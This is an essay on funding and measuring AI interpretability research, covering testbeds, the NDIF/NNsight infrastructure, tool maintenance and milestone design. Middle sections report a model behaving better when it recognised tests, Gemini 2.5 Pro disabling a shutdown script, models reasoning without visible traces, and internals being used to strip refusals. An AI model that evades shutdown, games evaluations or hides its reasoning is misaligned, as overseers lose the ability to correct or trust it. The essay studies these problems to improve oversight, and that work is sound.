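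Building a first testbed doesn't take a large program. Twenty-three researchers, mostly at universities, built MIB with money from various fellowships and grants. *The Model Organism Lottery* came out of a winter research program in London. A milestone-driven program would add a permanent examiner, who builds new models for each round, keeps them secret and compares every team's tool with ordinary questioning on the same budget. Academics have little reason to keep doing this for years, because they can't publish the secret models while the test is running.

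This makes testbeds a much better fit for an ARPA-style program than feature dictionaries. The manager can set clear targets, compare rival teams and pay a separate team to run the tests. An early milestone could be a tool that clearly outperforms questioning the model on planted behaviors, including when the model explains itself falsely. Larger awards should wait until a tool also helps with behaviors that arose naturally, which none of the three tools Karvonen and colleagues tested has yet done.

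## Would software and model access suit an organization that is meant to end?

Anyone who wants to train a dictionary or audit a model needs software that gives access to the model's internals and a machine big enough to run the model. A team can finish a software library and publish it, but keeping a large model available for other people's experiments costs money for as long as the service runs.

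### Reading, changing and repeating

Most experiments on a model's internals read some of its activations, change them, or do both. In activation patching, for example, researchers might ask a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and save one layer's activations. They then ask the same question about Oakland, pasting the saved activations into the same layer during that run. If the answer changes from Sacramento to Austin, the saved activations probably carried the information about the state.

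Researchers also want to repeat an experiment on other models, which is harder than it sounds because developers organize their code differently. The code for Llama models keeps the layers under "model.layers" and GPT-2's keeps them under "transformer.h", so a script written for one fails on the other.

TransformerLens, a library Neel Nanda created, originally dealt with this by rebuilding every model in one common form. Dumas (2025) notes in *nnterp* that someone had to adapt each new design by hand, and that the rebuilt model's numbers did not exactly match the original's. Loading was also slow. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured about 21 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, against 6 seconds with their own library, NNsight.

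NNsight runs the developer's original code, which keeps the numbers exact, but the names are inconsistent across models. Dumas's library, nnterp, adds standard names on top of NNsight and works with more than 50 models from 16 families.

### 810 gigabytes

Good software is no help to someone who cannot load the model. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and each normally takes two bytes:

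405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB

A high-end GPU of that period holds 80 GB, so storing the model's 810 GB of parameters takes eleven GPUs, not counting working memory. A typical server has eight, so a research group would need two servers and code to split the model between them. Storing each parameter in one byte would reduce the requirement to six GPUs, but this rounds the parameters and slightly changes the computations that the researchers want to study.

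Large experiments also produce a lot of data. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the start-up collected training data for a dictionary of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire saved one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, which took up 33 terabytes after compression. It used a modified version of a fast program for serving models to customers, and estimates that the job takes six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each. Few academic groups could borrow 80 GPUs for that long.

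### How NDIF shares one copy of a model

In 2024 NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for NDIF, the university's shared service for experiments on large models. An experiment goes through these steps:

1. The researcher writes ordinary Python code that specifies which activations to read, what to change and which results to keep.
2. NNsight does not run the code immediately. It converts it into a graph, a list of operations and the points where they connect to the model's own computation.
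3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF's server.
4. The server passes it to the GPUs that already hold the model, and they carry out the researcher's operations in the middle of the model's.
5. The server sends back only the results that the researcher asked to keep.

The graph cannot contain loops. For example, an experiment cannot use an activation from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 10.

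A researcher can develop an experiment on a small model at home, then run it on NDIF by changing the model's name and one setting. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NDIF was faster than loading and running the model on the researcher's own cluster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

Sharing a model is safe because one person's changes do not affect the copy that others use. Garçon, a similar system inside Anthropic, lets staff run any code on a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that running any code makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy. Petals, a volunteer network, avoids the problem by keeping researchers' code on their own computers, but then has to send large activations back and forth.

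NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B, a smaller OpenAI model and an image generator among the models NDIF offers. Users can also ask NDIF to load others. Anyone in the world can use NNsight on their own hardware, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the free computing is for researchers and educators with a US affiliation or collaborator.

NDIF's hardware is modest. A copy of its home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four older GPUs each. The eight H200s have about 1,130 GB of memory in total, which is enough for Llama 3.1 405B, or for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 at one byte per parameter, but not for both at once. The page marks these two models as "warm" and two smaller Llama models as "hot", which suggests that NDIF loads the largest ones only on request.

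Unlike NNsight, computing time on NDIF is not a public good, because a researcher running one model on the largest machine may keep everyone else from running a different model. Collecting the data for Goodfire's dictionary at Goodfire's speed would occupy one eight-GPU machine for about 60 hours.

It is hard to tell how much research NDIF has made possible. One of its pages counts 32 papers that used NDIF, while the copy of its home page counts more than 110 for NDIF and NNsight together. Both could be right, because many people run NNsight on their own computers. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract from Northeastern, mentions studies of how language models represent concepts in several languages, process sentences, and reason about what other people believe, but some of the researchers might have managed with a smaller model. The best evidence for NDIF would be a count of the papers that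 needed a model too large for the researchers' own hardware.

### One grant, four staff members

The grant runs from May 2024 through April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record. NSF had committed about $6.2 million of the $9 million by August 2025. The full amount would average $2.25 million a year, but this understates the cost of the service because the GPUs belong to Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois.

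NDIF lists five professors, three software engineers and an outreach manager, a much smaller team than a typical FRO's. The engineers have to keep the service running, improve NNsight, add models and help users, while the project runs a national training program. NSF does not appear to have announced funding for NDIF after April 2028.

### Who keeps the other tools alive

Three other widely used tools have quite different sources of support:

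| Tool | What it does | Who has paid | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Reads and changes activations | Small grants and donors | One main maintainer, with volunteers |
| Neuronpedia | Hosts feature dictionaries and lets people test them in a browser | Charitable funds and donors | A very small team |
| circuit-tracer | Traces how features lead to an output | Anthropic, for the first version | Two Anthropic fellows, later with outside contributors |

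TransformerLens has come closest to running out of support. In 2025 its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, used Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, to ask for $10,000 for two months of work and $3,000 for an assistant. He said $30,000 would be enough to manage the library for the rest of the year. A supporter counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on the library, including some from Meta and the AI safety organization Redwood Research. At Meyer's rate of $5,000 a month, a full year of his work would have cost $60,000, or about $120 per repository.

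Nanda paid for the first two months, and Meyer later reported that he had funding through the end of the year. Larson (2026) writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that Meyer then needed to step back, but does not say why, so money may not have been the reason. Larson, a software engineer who knew Meyer from an earlier job, took over in February 2026. Whatever the reason for the change, hundreds of projects depended on one person, and it was lucky that a former colleague was willing to replace him.

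Larson also explains that most of the maintainers' effort went into fitting every new model design into TransformerLens's common form, so support for new models fell behind and requests piled up. Version 3.0 instead keeps the developer's code and adds a small adapter for each design. It supports 48 designs, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out.

The change created new maintenance work. Earlier versions adjusted a model's parameters by default to make them easier to analyze, while the new version leaves them alone unless the user asks. So an old experiment could give different numbers if someone moved it to the new version without reading the guide. Larson also has to keep old names working so that existing code doesn't break, and expects to drop some eventually.

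Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2. Its early funding included a year of support from the charitable Long-Term Future Fund, when it had one full-time engineer. It now accepts donations through a host non-profit and has said it has no plans to make money. By March 2025 it held explanations for over 50 million features (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*).

Lin, who founded Neuronpedia, admits that collaborations with researchers did not scale well because his team had too few engineers. The team paused most major changes for two months to publish the code and let researchers add their own features. Neuronpedia has since released tools with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so it has been useful despite its small team. But the field's richest companies now rely partly on a charity to display their work.

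Anthropic's circuit-tracing software is an example. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, with the library and Neuronpedia's team with the website. The dictionaries for one of the first models came from Google DeepMind. A year later Hanna was still updating the library, with help from a researcher who had built new dictionaries at Meta. The company's release has lasted so far, but outsiders share the work and Anthropic has no obvious duty to continue its part.

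### Another library for the problem of too many libraries

These tools overlap a lot. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, complain that circuit-finding tools are spread over several libraries, and *Interpreto* (2025) describes a similar problem with tools for explaining language models. Both projects responded by releasing another library. Dumas and the TransformerLens maintainers also separately reached nearly the same solution of keeping a model's original code and adding standard names on top.

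The same thing is happening with speed. Companies serve models with highly optimized programs such as vLLM, which normally give researchers little access to the models' internals. *vLLM-Lens* adds this access, and its developers measured it as 8 to 44 times faster than existing tools on a single GPU. It is less flexible than those tools, and the developers expect a planned version of NNsight to catch up. In August 2026 Neuronpedia released its own vLLM-based engine, which can read or change a model at 34 standard points. Goodfire had already modified a competitor to vLLM for its work on Kimi K2.

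Some of this duplication is useful, because nobody knew in advance which design would work best, and TransformerLens improved by abandoning its original design. But having four teams each update their software for every new model would be wasteful, and small differences between libraries can give two studies different results.

An FRO could combine the best parts of existing libraries into one well-tested core. The maintainers of those libraries would need to agree, or the FRO would only add another library.

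AI has also made interpretability tools much cheaper to build. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) say in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that a new tool often takes a few dollars and a good prompt, but that people then have trouble finding it. Larson is working on a way for Claude to draft the adapters for new models. If this continues, money will matter less for writing code and more for checking it, supporting users and paying for GPUs.

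### Building it and running it

Building a system like NDIF resembles an FRO's usual task. It takes several engineers a few years, they can tell when it works, and the result is free for everyone. But a university has already built one for less than half of what a small FRO costs. A new FRO would need a harder target, such as quick and flexible access to open-weight models with a trillion parameters.

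Running the system is more like running a telescope or a supercomputer center. GPUs wear out, users need help, and researchers lose interest in old models. By late 2026, Llama 3.1 405B was more than two years old and DeepSeek R1 was nearly two. An FRO would have to hand the service over when it closed, and NDIF will face the same problem when its grant ends in 2028.

A national computing program is probably the best home for the service. NDIF already uses resources from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF is turning from a pilot into what NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* calls "a sustained national capability". Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) reports a five-year, $35 million agreement to continue it, or $7 million a year. NDIF would use almost a third of that at its current yearly average, so it would need its own funding.

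There is a precedent, since NSF is paying the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, to turn a pilot network for sharing scientific data into a national service. The Energy Department is another possible host. In May 2026, its Argonne National Laboratory launched a service that lets researchers use large models on its supercomputers (Collins, 2026, *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science*). The service is meant to help scientists analyze data and test ideas, so Argonne would probably have to add a tool like NNsight before they could study the models themselves.

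A company could also run the service, since a host can charge for GPU time, which the maker of a free library cannot do. In December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, a paid interface that let outside developers adjust features in two Llama models. Its early users included the Japanese company Rakuten and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety. But a company can change its product whenever its customers want something else.

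A third possibility is for several institutions to run their own copies. NDIF has published its server code, and eDIF, the European project, follows the same approach. Running several copies would protect researchers' access if one host closed, but each host would need its own GPUs and engineers.

The NNsight library could go to a foundation, as the Lean FRO plans for Lean. A few companies that use the library could cover two or three salaries much more easily than a growing GPU bill. Separating the library from the service would also keep a funding gap at one from immediately endangering the other. NDIF should decide this well before April 2028, because engineers will start looking for other jobs when their grant is about to end.

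### Access to private models

None of these arrangements would let outsiders study the internals of a private frontier model without the owner's agreement, even with a bigger budget or better software. Anthropic's own researchers have used Garçon to inspect its models remotely since at least 2021, so remote inspection is clearly possible, and the obstacle is letting outsiders do it.

David Bau, who directs NDIF, has proposed a compromise. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024), he suggests that researchers send their experiments to a private model and receive the results, while the parameters stay where they are. Three safeguards would protect the owner:

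- contracts that forbid anyone to extract the parameters
- a limit on how much data all the users together can download
- a neutral host with no reason to compete with the model's owner or the researchers

The download limit works because models are large. If all the users of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B could download a combined total of only 1 GB a day, copying its 810 GB of parameters would take more than two years, giving the host plenty of time to notice the copying.

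But the same limit would rule out some legitimate research. Goodfire's activations took up 33 terabytes, about 40 times the size of those parameters, and would take 90 years to download at 1 GB a day. Researchers would instead have to train a dictionary on the host's machines and download only the finished dictionary. NNsight allows training inside an experiment, but the owner or host would have to supply a lot more computing power.

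Model owners have secrets besides the parameters. Researchers who can read a model's activations can tell its width from their length, and can easily count its layers. Anthropic, which kept the size of Claude 3 Sonnet secret, would presumably object to revealing such details through an interface. Outsiders could also use a model's internals to train a cheaper imitation, or suppress the features that make it refuse dangerous requests. A download limit would do little to prevent any of this. The owner would need to vet researchers, restrict which layers they can access, keep records of their experiments and perhaps review results before publication. Each of these measures would make access safer for the company but reduce the researchers' independence.

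A neutral host is also hard to find. Bau suggests that the NSF service could be the first, but a company would have to trust a university project with its model's parameters, its most valuable asset. If the company hosts the model itself, the parameters are safer, but outsiders have to trust that they are studying the same model the public uses.

In March 2025 Bau and researchers from MIT, Goodfire and the non-profit laboratory Transluce asked the US government for help. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) recommends long-term funding for projects like NDIF, computing reserved for interpretability, and a NIST working group to write technical standards for this kind of access. All four researchers would benefit from more support for their field, and two of them, Bau and Goodfire's Tom McGrath, lead organizations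 that could provide such access.

A standard would save a company that already wanted to open its models from having to invent the safeguards itself, but it would not give an unwilling company a reason to agree. Bau and colleagues try to supply one by arguing that secrecy hurts American companies. They write that researchers who wanted to understand reasoning models had turned to China's DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI's were closed. That harms American research, but a company with its own interpretability team may barely notice. OpenAI has since released open-weight models, including one that NDIF serves, while keeping its strongest models private.

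Governments have more leverage because they buy these models and could require access for independent researchers in their contracts. An ARPA-style program might negotiate access for its own teams, though AI Forge has not promised this, and the access could end with the program. Lasting access would need a long-term agreement and a permanent host. It would be sensible to test such an agreement on a company's retired models, since their secrets are worth less to competitors and researchers could still learn whether the safeguards leave enough freedom for useful work.

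## Can progress in understanding a model be written as a milestone?

A funder can check whether a software library runs or whether the models in a testbed show their planted behaviors. These tools are meant to improve people's understanding of models, which is harder to check. Without some measure of understanding, the manager of an ARPA-style program would have no good way to decide which projects to continue.

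### What makes a problem suit the ARPA model

Azoulay and colleagues set three conditions:

1. The research has a clear mission, with goals and sub-goals that people can measure.
2. The technology exists but is at an early stage, with a lot of room to improve.
3. Obstacles keep private companies from developing the technology or bringing it into use.

Interpretability meets the condition about early technology fairly easily. Azoulay and colleagues describe progress as an S-curve, in which extra effort brings small gains at first, then large ones, then small ones again as the technology matures. ARPA agencies belong near the start of the curve. Feature dictionaries and circuit tracing are probably there, since both exist and neither is reliable. But the start of an S-curve looks much like a dead end, because a lot of effort brings little improvement in both cases. A manager who gets weak results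 from sparse autoencoders can't tell from those results alone whether the method is at an early stage or a dead end.

Interpretability only partly meets the condition about obstacles. Azoulay and colleagues contrast energy, where a new technology needs a lot of capital and immediately faces established competitors, with drug development, where large firms buy promising start-ups. Interpretability partly resembles each. Outsiders need the owner's permission to test a method on a private frontier model, and free tools are hard to make money from, but an AI company can quickly use a good method on its own models. The field isn't tiny either. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse-engineering models. The case for public money is therefore stronger for independent inspection than for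 methods that companies want for themselves.

The condition about measurement is the hardest to meet. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of the BRAIN Initiative, a US government project to revolutionize understanding of the human brain. They think it may be a poor fit for the ARPA model because the degree to which scientists understand the brain "is not practically measurable". The same objection applies to AI:

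1. An ARPA-style program needs goals whose progress a manager can track.
2. Nobody can track how well researchers understand an AI model.
3. So a program to understand AI models does not suit the ARPA form.

The first premise is a judgment based on how DARPA and ARPA-E work, and it may be too strict. When DARPA did its early work on the internet, it relied more on backing good people than on milestones. But a manager who can end projects needs some evidence of which ones are failing, so a weaker version of the premise is hard to deny.

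The fact that a model is much easier to study than a brain doesn't refute the second premise. Researchers can read every activation in a model, repeat a computation exactly and change any part of it. This gives them more data, but it doesn't address the objection that there is no scale for measuring understanding.

Neuroscience also shows, though, that a field can contain projects with good numerical targets even if nobody can measure its overall aim. E11 Bio wants to help people understand brains, and its target is to make wiring maps a hundred times cheaper. The objection therefore applies only to a program whose own goal is understanding. Interpretability researchers have been arguing about how to judge that kind of work since late 2025. Both sides think they can measure progress but disagree about what to measure.

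### Pragmatic interpretability: judge an explanation by its use

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reported that by September 2025 Nanda thought the most ambitious version of this goal was probably dead. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had changed its approach and urged others to do the same.

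The team blames part of its slow progress on judging sparse autoencoders mainly by reconstruction error. The error fell, but nobody knew how small it had to be before an autoencoder became useful. The team learned far more from practical tests, such as comparing the autoencoders with linear probes.

It now begins with a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and then looks for a "proxy task" that researchers can attempt on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star. For example, the North Star might be to stop models from behaving differently during tests, and the proxy task might be to suppress that behavior in one current model.

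In Anthropic's usual tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognizing tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested. When the team subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

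The result was useful, but raising the rate of misbehavior would have been a dangerous milestone, because a team could reach it simply by making the model worse. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a steering vector might add misalignment by accident, though they doubt that it did here. The project is one of the best examples of pragmatic interpretability, but it would also have been hard to schedule. It began as curiosity about what would happen if the model thought it was in real use, and several other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without bringing out the hidden behavior. Lindsey told Nanda and colleagues that objective tasks help him as a final check but not much during the research.

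Other proxy tasks are easier to write into a contract. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. If that was right, a clearer prompt should solve the problem. When the team told the model that the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

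A program could therefore fund explanations that predict which small change will stop an unwanted behavior. Nanda and colleagues could probably accept a milestone such as explaining ten natural failures in a newly released model and correctly predicting the effect of a change in at least eight of them. But they solved the shutdown case without looking inside the model. A program to develop tools for studying a model's internals would also have to require that the tools clearly outperform ordinary questioning, as in a milestone for detecting planted behaviors.

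Pragmatists in interpretability research fear spending months on fascinating work that leads nowhere, so they try to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is promising and drop it if they see no signs of progress. They also worry that their measures could mislead them. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. If a proxy task stops tracking the real goal, they want to replace it, so even they would object to a numerical target that stayed fixed for four years.

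### Ambitious interpretability: judge the explanation itself

Four days later, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, published a reply of sorts. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger. He also expects future AI to look very different from current models, and argues that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

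Gao thinks ambitious research has good measures too. In one, researchers write down when a feature should be active, replace its real values with the ones their explanation predicts, and see whether the model still performs as well. Another tests circuits much as MIB does, by changing the rest of the network.

Suppose that a model's average prediction error is 3.0, that it rises to 7.0 when researchers erase the information in a layer, and that it is 3.4 when they use the explanation's values instead. The explanation has recovered

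(7.0 − 3.4) / (7.0 − 3.0) = 90%

of the layer's contribution. This is certainly measurable, but the manager still doesn't know what is in the other 10%. It could be harmless detail, or it could include the rare computation that makes the model deceive someone. Nanda and colleagues raised the same problem about reconstruction error.

Gao admits that the strictest tests give a score of exactly zero to every existing technique. A test that everyone fails can't tell a manager which team to keep, so he suggests using weaker tests and making them stricter over time. For circuits, his description implies a ladder of three tests, in which the model has to go on performing a task while researchers:

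1. replace everything outside the circuit with its average activity on that task
2. replace it with its average activity on all kinds of text
3. apply causal scrubbing, a stricter method that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference

Gao and his colleagues have passed the second test with some small circuits, which are also much simpler than earlier ones. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads, parts of the network that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500, and the explanation left out other important parts of the network. Gao's team can explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team had an advantage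 because it trained its own models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers had to work with an existing one.

Gao's next big target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. A program could set milestones for how well the model performs, how much of it the explanations cover and which test the explanations must pass. A program manager can also pay researchers directly to use a stricter test. Gao points out that academic publishing gives them little reason to do so, because their results may look no more impressive than the last paper's.

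Researchers who favor ambitious interpretability fear that such milestones would slowly push out the work they value most. In a comment on the pragmatic essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. The blog post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the more practical complaint that interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but are judged against people who only have to prompt it. Research then survives if it beats prompting, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

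Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though they disagree among themselves about how many. They think most of the field already does. Ngo's examples also have a selection problem, since people remember Newton's mechanics but not his years of work on alchemy. A funder has to decide what to fund before it knows whether a project will turn out like the mechanics or the alchemy.

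Another objection is that full understanding may be impossible. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a complete answer to one question would require proof that nothing elsewhere in the network contradicts it. Gao agrees that the goal may be unachievable. This matters less for a program, because an interpretable GPT-1 would be valuable even if nobody ever made a frontier model interpretable.

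Both sides therefore think progress can be tracked. They are right about particular explanations but not about understanding in general, and all their measures have loopholes. "Understand AI models" is still a bad goal for an ARPA-style program, but such a program could reasonably aim to diagnose failures in new models more accurately than an auditor who can only talk to them.

But easily measured work may need public money least. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has also moved away from trying to fully understand mechanisms and toward work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why Claude misbehaved. If AI companies pay for useful short-term work and leave slower research to others, a public program has to choose between research that is easy to judge and research that nobody else will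 fund. It could still do short-term work that companies won't do in public, such as inspecting one company's models with another's methods.

### Reliable detection by 2027

The best-known deadline in the field comes from Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. To use this as a milestone, a program would have to define almost every word, including "reliably," "most" and "problems." The date is also unclear. As of early December 2026, Anthropic has less than four weeks left if "by 2027" means before the year begins, and almost 13 months if it means by the end of the year.

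In the same essay, Amodei describes success as a "brain scan" that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power, and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He bets strongly that interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. So either the 2027 goal describes something less than the full scan, or it was meant to be a stretch. He also thought it was too early to require such scans by law because it wasn't clear what companies should be required to do, and a program manager drafting a contract would have had the same problem.

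The hardest word to define is "most", because nobody knows how many problems a model has. An auditor who finds 40 could have found nearly all of them or only a tenth. One solution is to agree on a list. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) uses public benchmarks for ten categories of failure, such as violating people's privacy. With that list, a scan that reliably detected six of the ten would count as detecting "most" problems. But a brain scan should also find problems that nobody has thought to list.

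Ecologists have a similar difficulty when they count fish, and their solution might help. Two teams could audit the same model without talking to each other. If one finds *a* problems, the other finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, a simple estimate of the total is

*N* = *ab* / *m*

If one team finds 30 problems and the other finds 20, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 50. Together they have found 38, or 76% of that total. The estimate assumes that all problems are equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. If some of a model's behavior stays hidden from both teams, the true total is higher and the share found is lower. A manager could check later by counting the serious problems users discover in the first six months after release and seeing how many the audit had flagged.

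Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a test for the 2027 goal or announced that it has met the goal, and the available evidence suggests that it hasn't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and warns that some kinds of misalignment that appear only in certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which makes its behavior harder to monitor from outside and increases the need for tools that examine the model's internals.

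Recent results with such tools are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. On AuditBench, tools that read or alter a model's internals added little overall. These tools are some way from reliably detecting most problems, though Anthropic may have better methods that it hasn't published.

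The company has written a clearer goal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a February plan to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. By January 1, 2027, the method had to match or beat all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. A report would compare the two sets of findings. Anthropic declared the goal complete on October 6, after comparing its automated system with bug bounties that ran from April to September.

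The goal was to do at least as well as a particular group of people, so nobody had to know how many jailbreaks existed. An interpretability milestone could use the same kind of comparison. Two equally skilled teams would audit the same models with the same budget, but only one would have access to the internals. To meet the milestone, that team would have to find more serious problems than the other. This is less inspiring than a brain scan, but the result would be clear to both teams. Anthropic judged its own success, whereas a program could appoint an outside evaluator, as TrojAI did.

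### Plans that last longer than the models

A clear milestone can still become irrelevant before a program ends. An FRO may last seven years and XAI lasted four, but companies now replace their leading models within months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that "now everything is happening faster" and calls for limits on the speed of AI development. Such limits would give interpretability more time, but program planners cannot count on them.

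New models also bring new problems. Nanda and colleagues note that researchers had for years discussed models that behave differently during tests, but had seen only minor signs of it before 2025. A five-year plan written in 2024 would probably have had no milestone for this problem, yet a year later it had made Anthropic's own alignment tests unreliable. New models can also make existing methods fail. Many standard tools trace how one activation affects the next, which is much harder when a model's answer depends on thousands of words of its own reasoning, each partly chosen at random.

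Goals can change, as they already do at ARPA-E and in Convergent's FROs. To stop teams from quietly dropping goals they are about to miss, a program could copy a safeguard from Anthropic's safety roadmap. Anthropic archives the original wording of any goal it completes or substantially changes. Outsiders can then see whether a goal changed because the field changed or because the work went badly.

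A milestone could also require teams to diagnose failures in whichever major open-weight models had come out in the previous six months, rather than in a named model. The teams would not know the models in advance, so they would have to develop methods that work on unfamiliar ones. Scores from different years would be harder to compare because the models would differ. The evaluator could deal with this by running the same simple methods, such as questioning the model, in every round and reporting how far each team beat them.

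The rapid release of new models is less of a problem for some ambitious research. New models can't make Gao's goal of an interpretable GPT-1 outdated, because GPT-1 was already obsolete when Gao proposed that goal. Nanda and colleagues mention superposition as a topic that has stayed relevant for years and across different kinds of model. A project on such a question could keep the same target for five years. The risk is that the answer arrives after companies have deployed the systems it was supposed to make safe.

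## What would a new organization add, and who has proposed one?

A funder who can write a good milestone still has to decide whom to fund. By late 2026, interpretability already had company teams, a start-up worth more than $1 billion, a non-profit laboratory and several grant programs. A new organization is worth creating only if it would do something that these do not.

### Who pays for interpretability now

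In July 2025, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, guessed in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers worldwide, mostly at a handful of companies and academic labs. If each cost $300,000 a year with overhead, the whole field would have cost less than $45 million a year. The field has probably grown since then, but 20 more people would still make a noticeable difference.

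Goodfire has had little trouble raising money. It raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. A later round raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, which reportedly declined.

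Goodfire publishes a lot of research and has given away some of its work, including dictionaries for two Llama models in January 2025. But its main platform, which helps people understand, change and monitor models, is for its own researchers and customers.

Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that launched in October 2024, looks more like an FRO. It set a one-year fundraising target of $11 million on Manifund and planned to spend 60% of it on expanding its research, with ten times as much computing power and a dedicated infrastructure team. Its open tools include written descriptions of individual neurons, which people have downloaded more than 12,000 times.

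Interpretability is only part of Transluce's work, though. More than 25 organizations have used its tool Docent, which analyzes AI agents' actions rather than the model's internals. Transluce also works on child safety and government policy. It has no planned end date. It earns about a fifth of its funding and hopes to turn that income into a sustainable business.

The main grant program specifically for interpretability comes from the charity Schmidt Sciences. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years, with a deadline in May 2026. Applicants can ask for time on Schmidt Sciences' computers instead of money for computing, according to *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a contest between red teams and blue teams, in which the blue teams must detect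 deceptive behavior without knowing in advance what it is. The contest is close to the sealed testbed that an ARPA-style program could run. But Schmidt Sciences calls the program a pilot, and a single contest would not replace an examiner who builds new test models year after year.

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a larger fund, the Alignment Project, for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund has raised £27 million and chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Interpretability may receive very little of this money, because the projects range from learning theory to economics. The institute had planned another round for the summer of 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar program unlikely that year.

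AI companies supply part of this money too. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total, on the grounds that no single organization can make advanced AI safe. Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft also back it.

Ordinary academic grants are much smaller. The charitable funder Coefficient Giving awarded Sarah Wiegreffe $270,000 to test whether the written reasoning of AI models stays transparent (University of Maryland, *Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency*, 2026). At the rate above, that would not pay for one FRO employee for a year. But donors do sometimes give on the scale of an FRO. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

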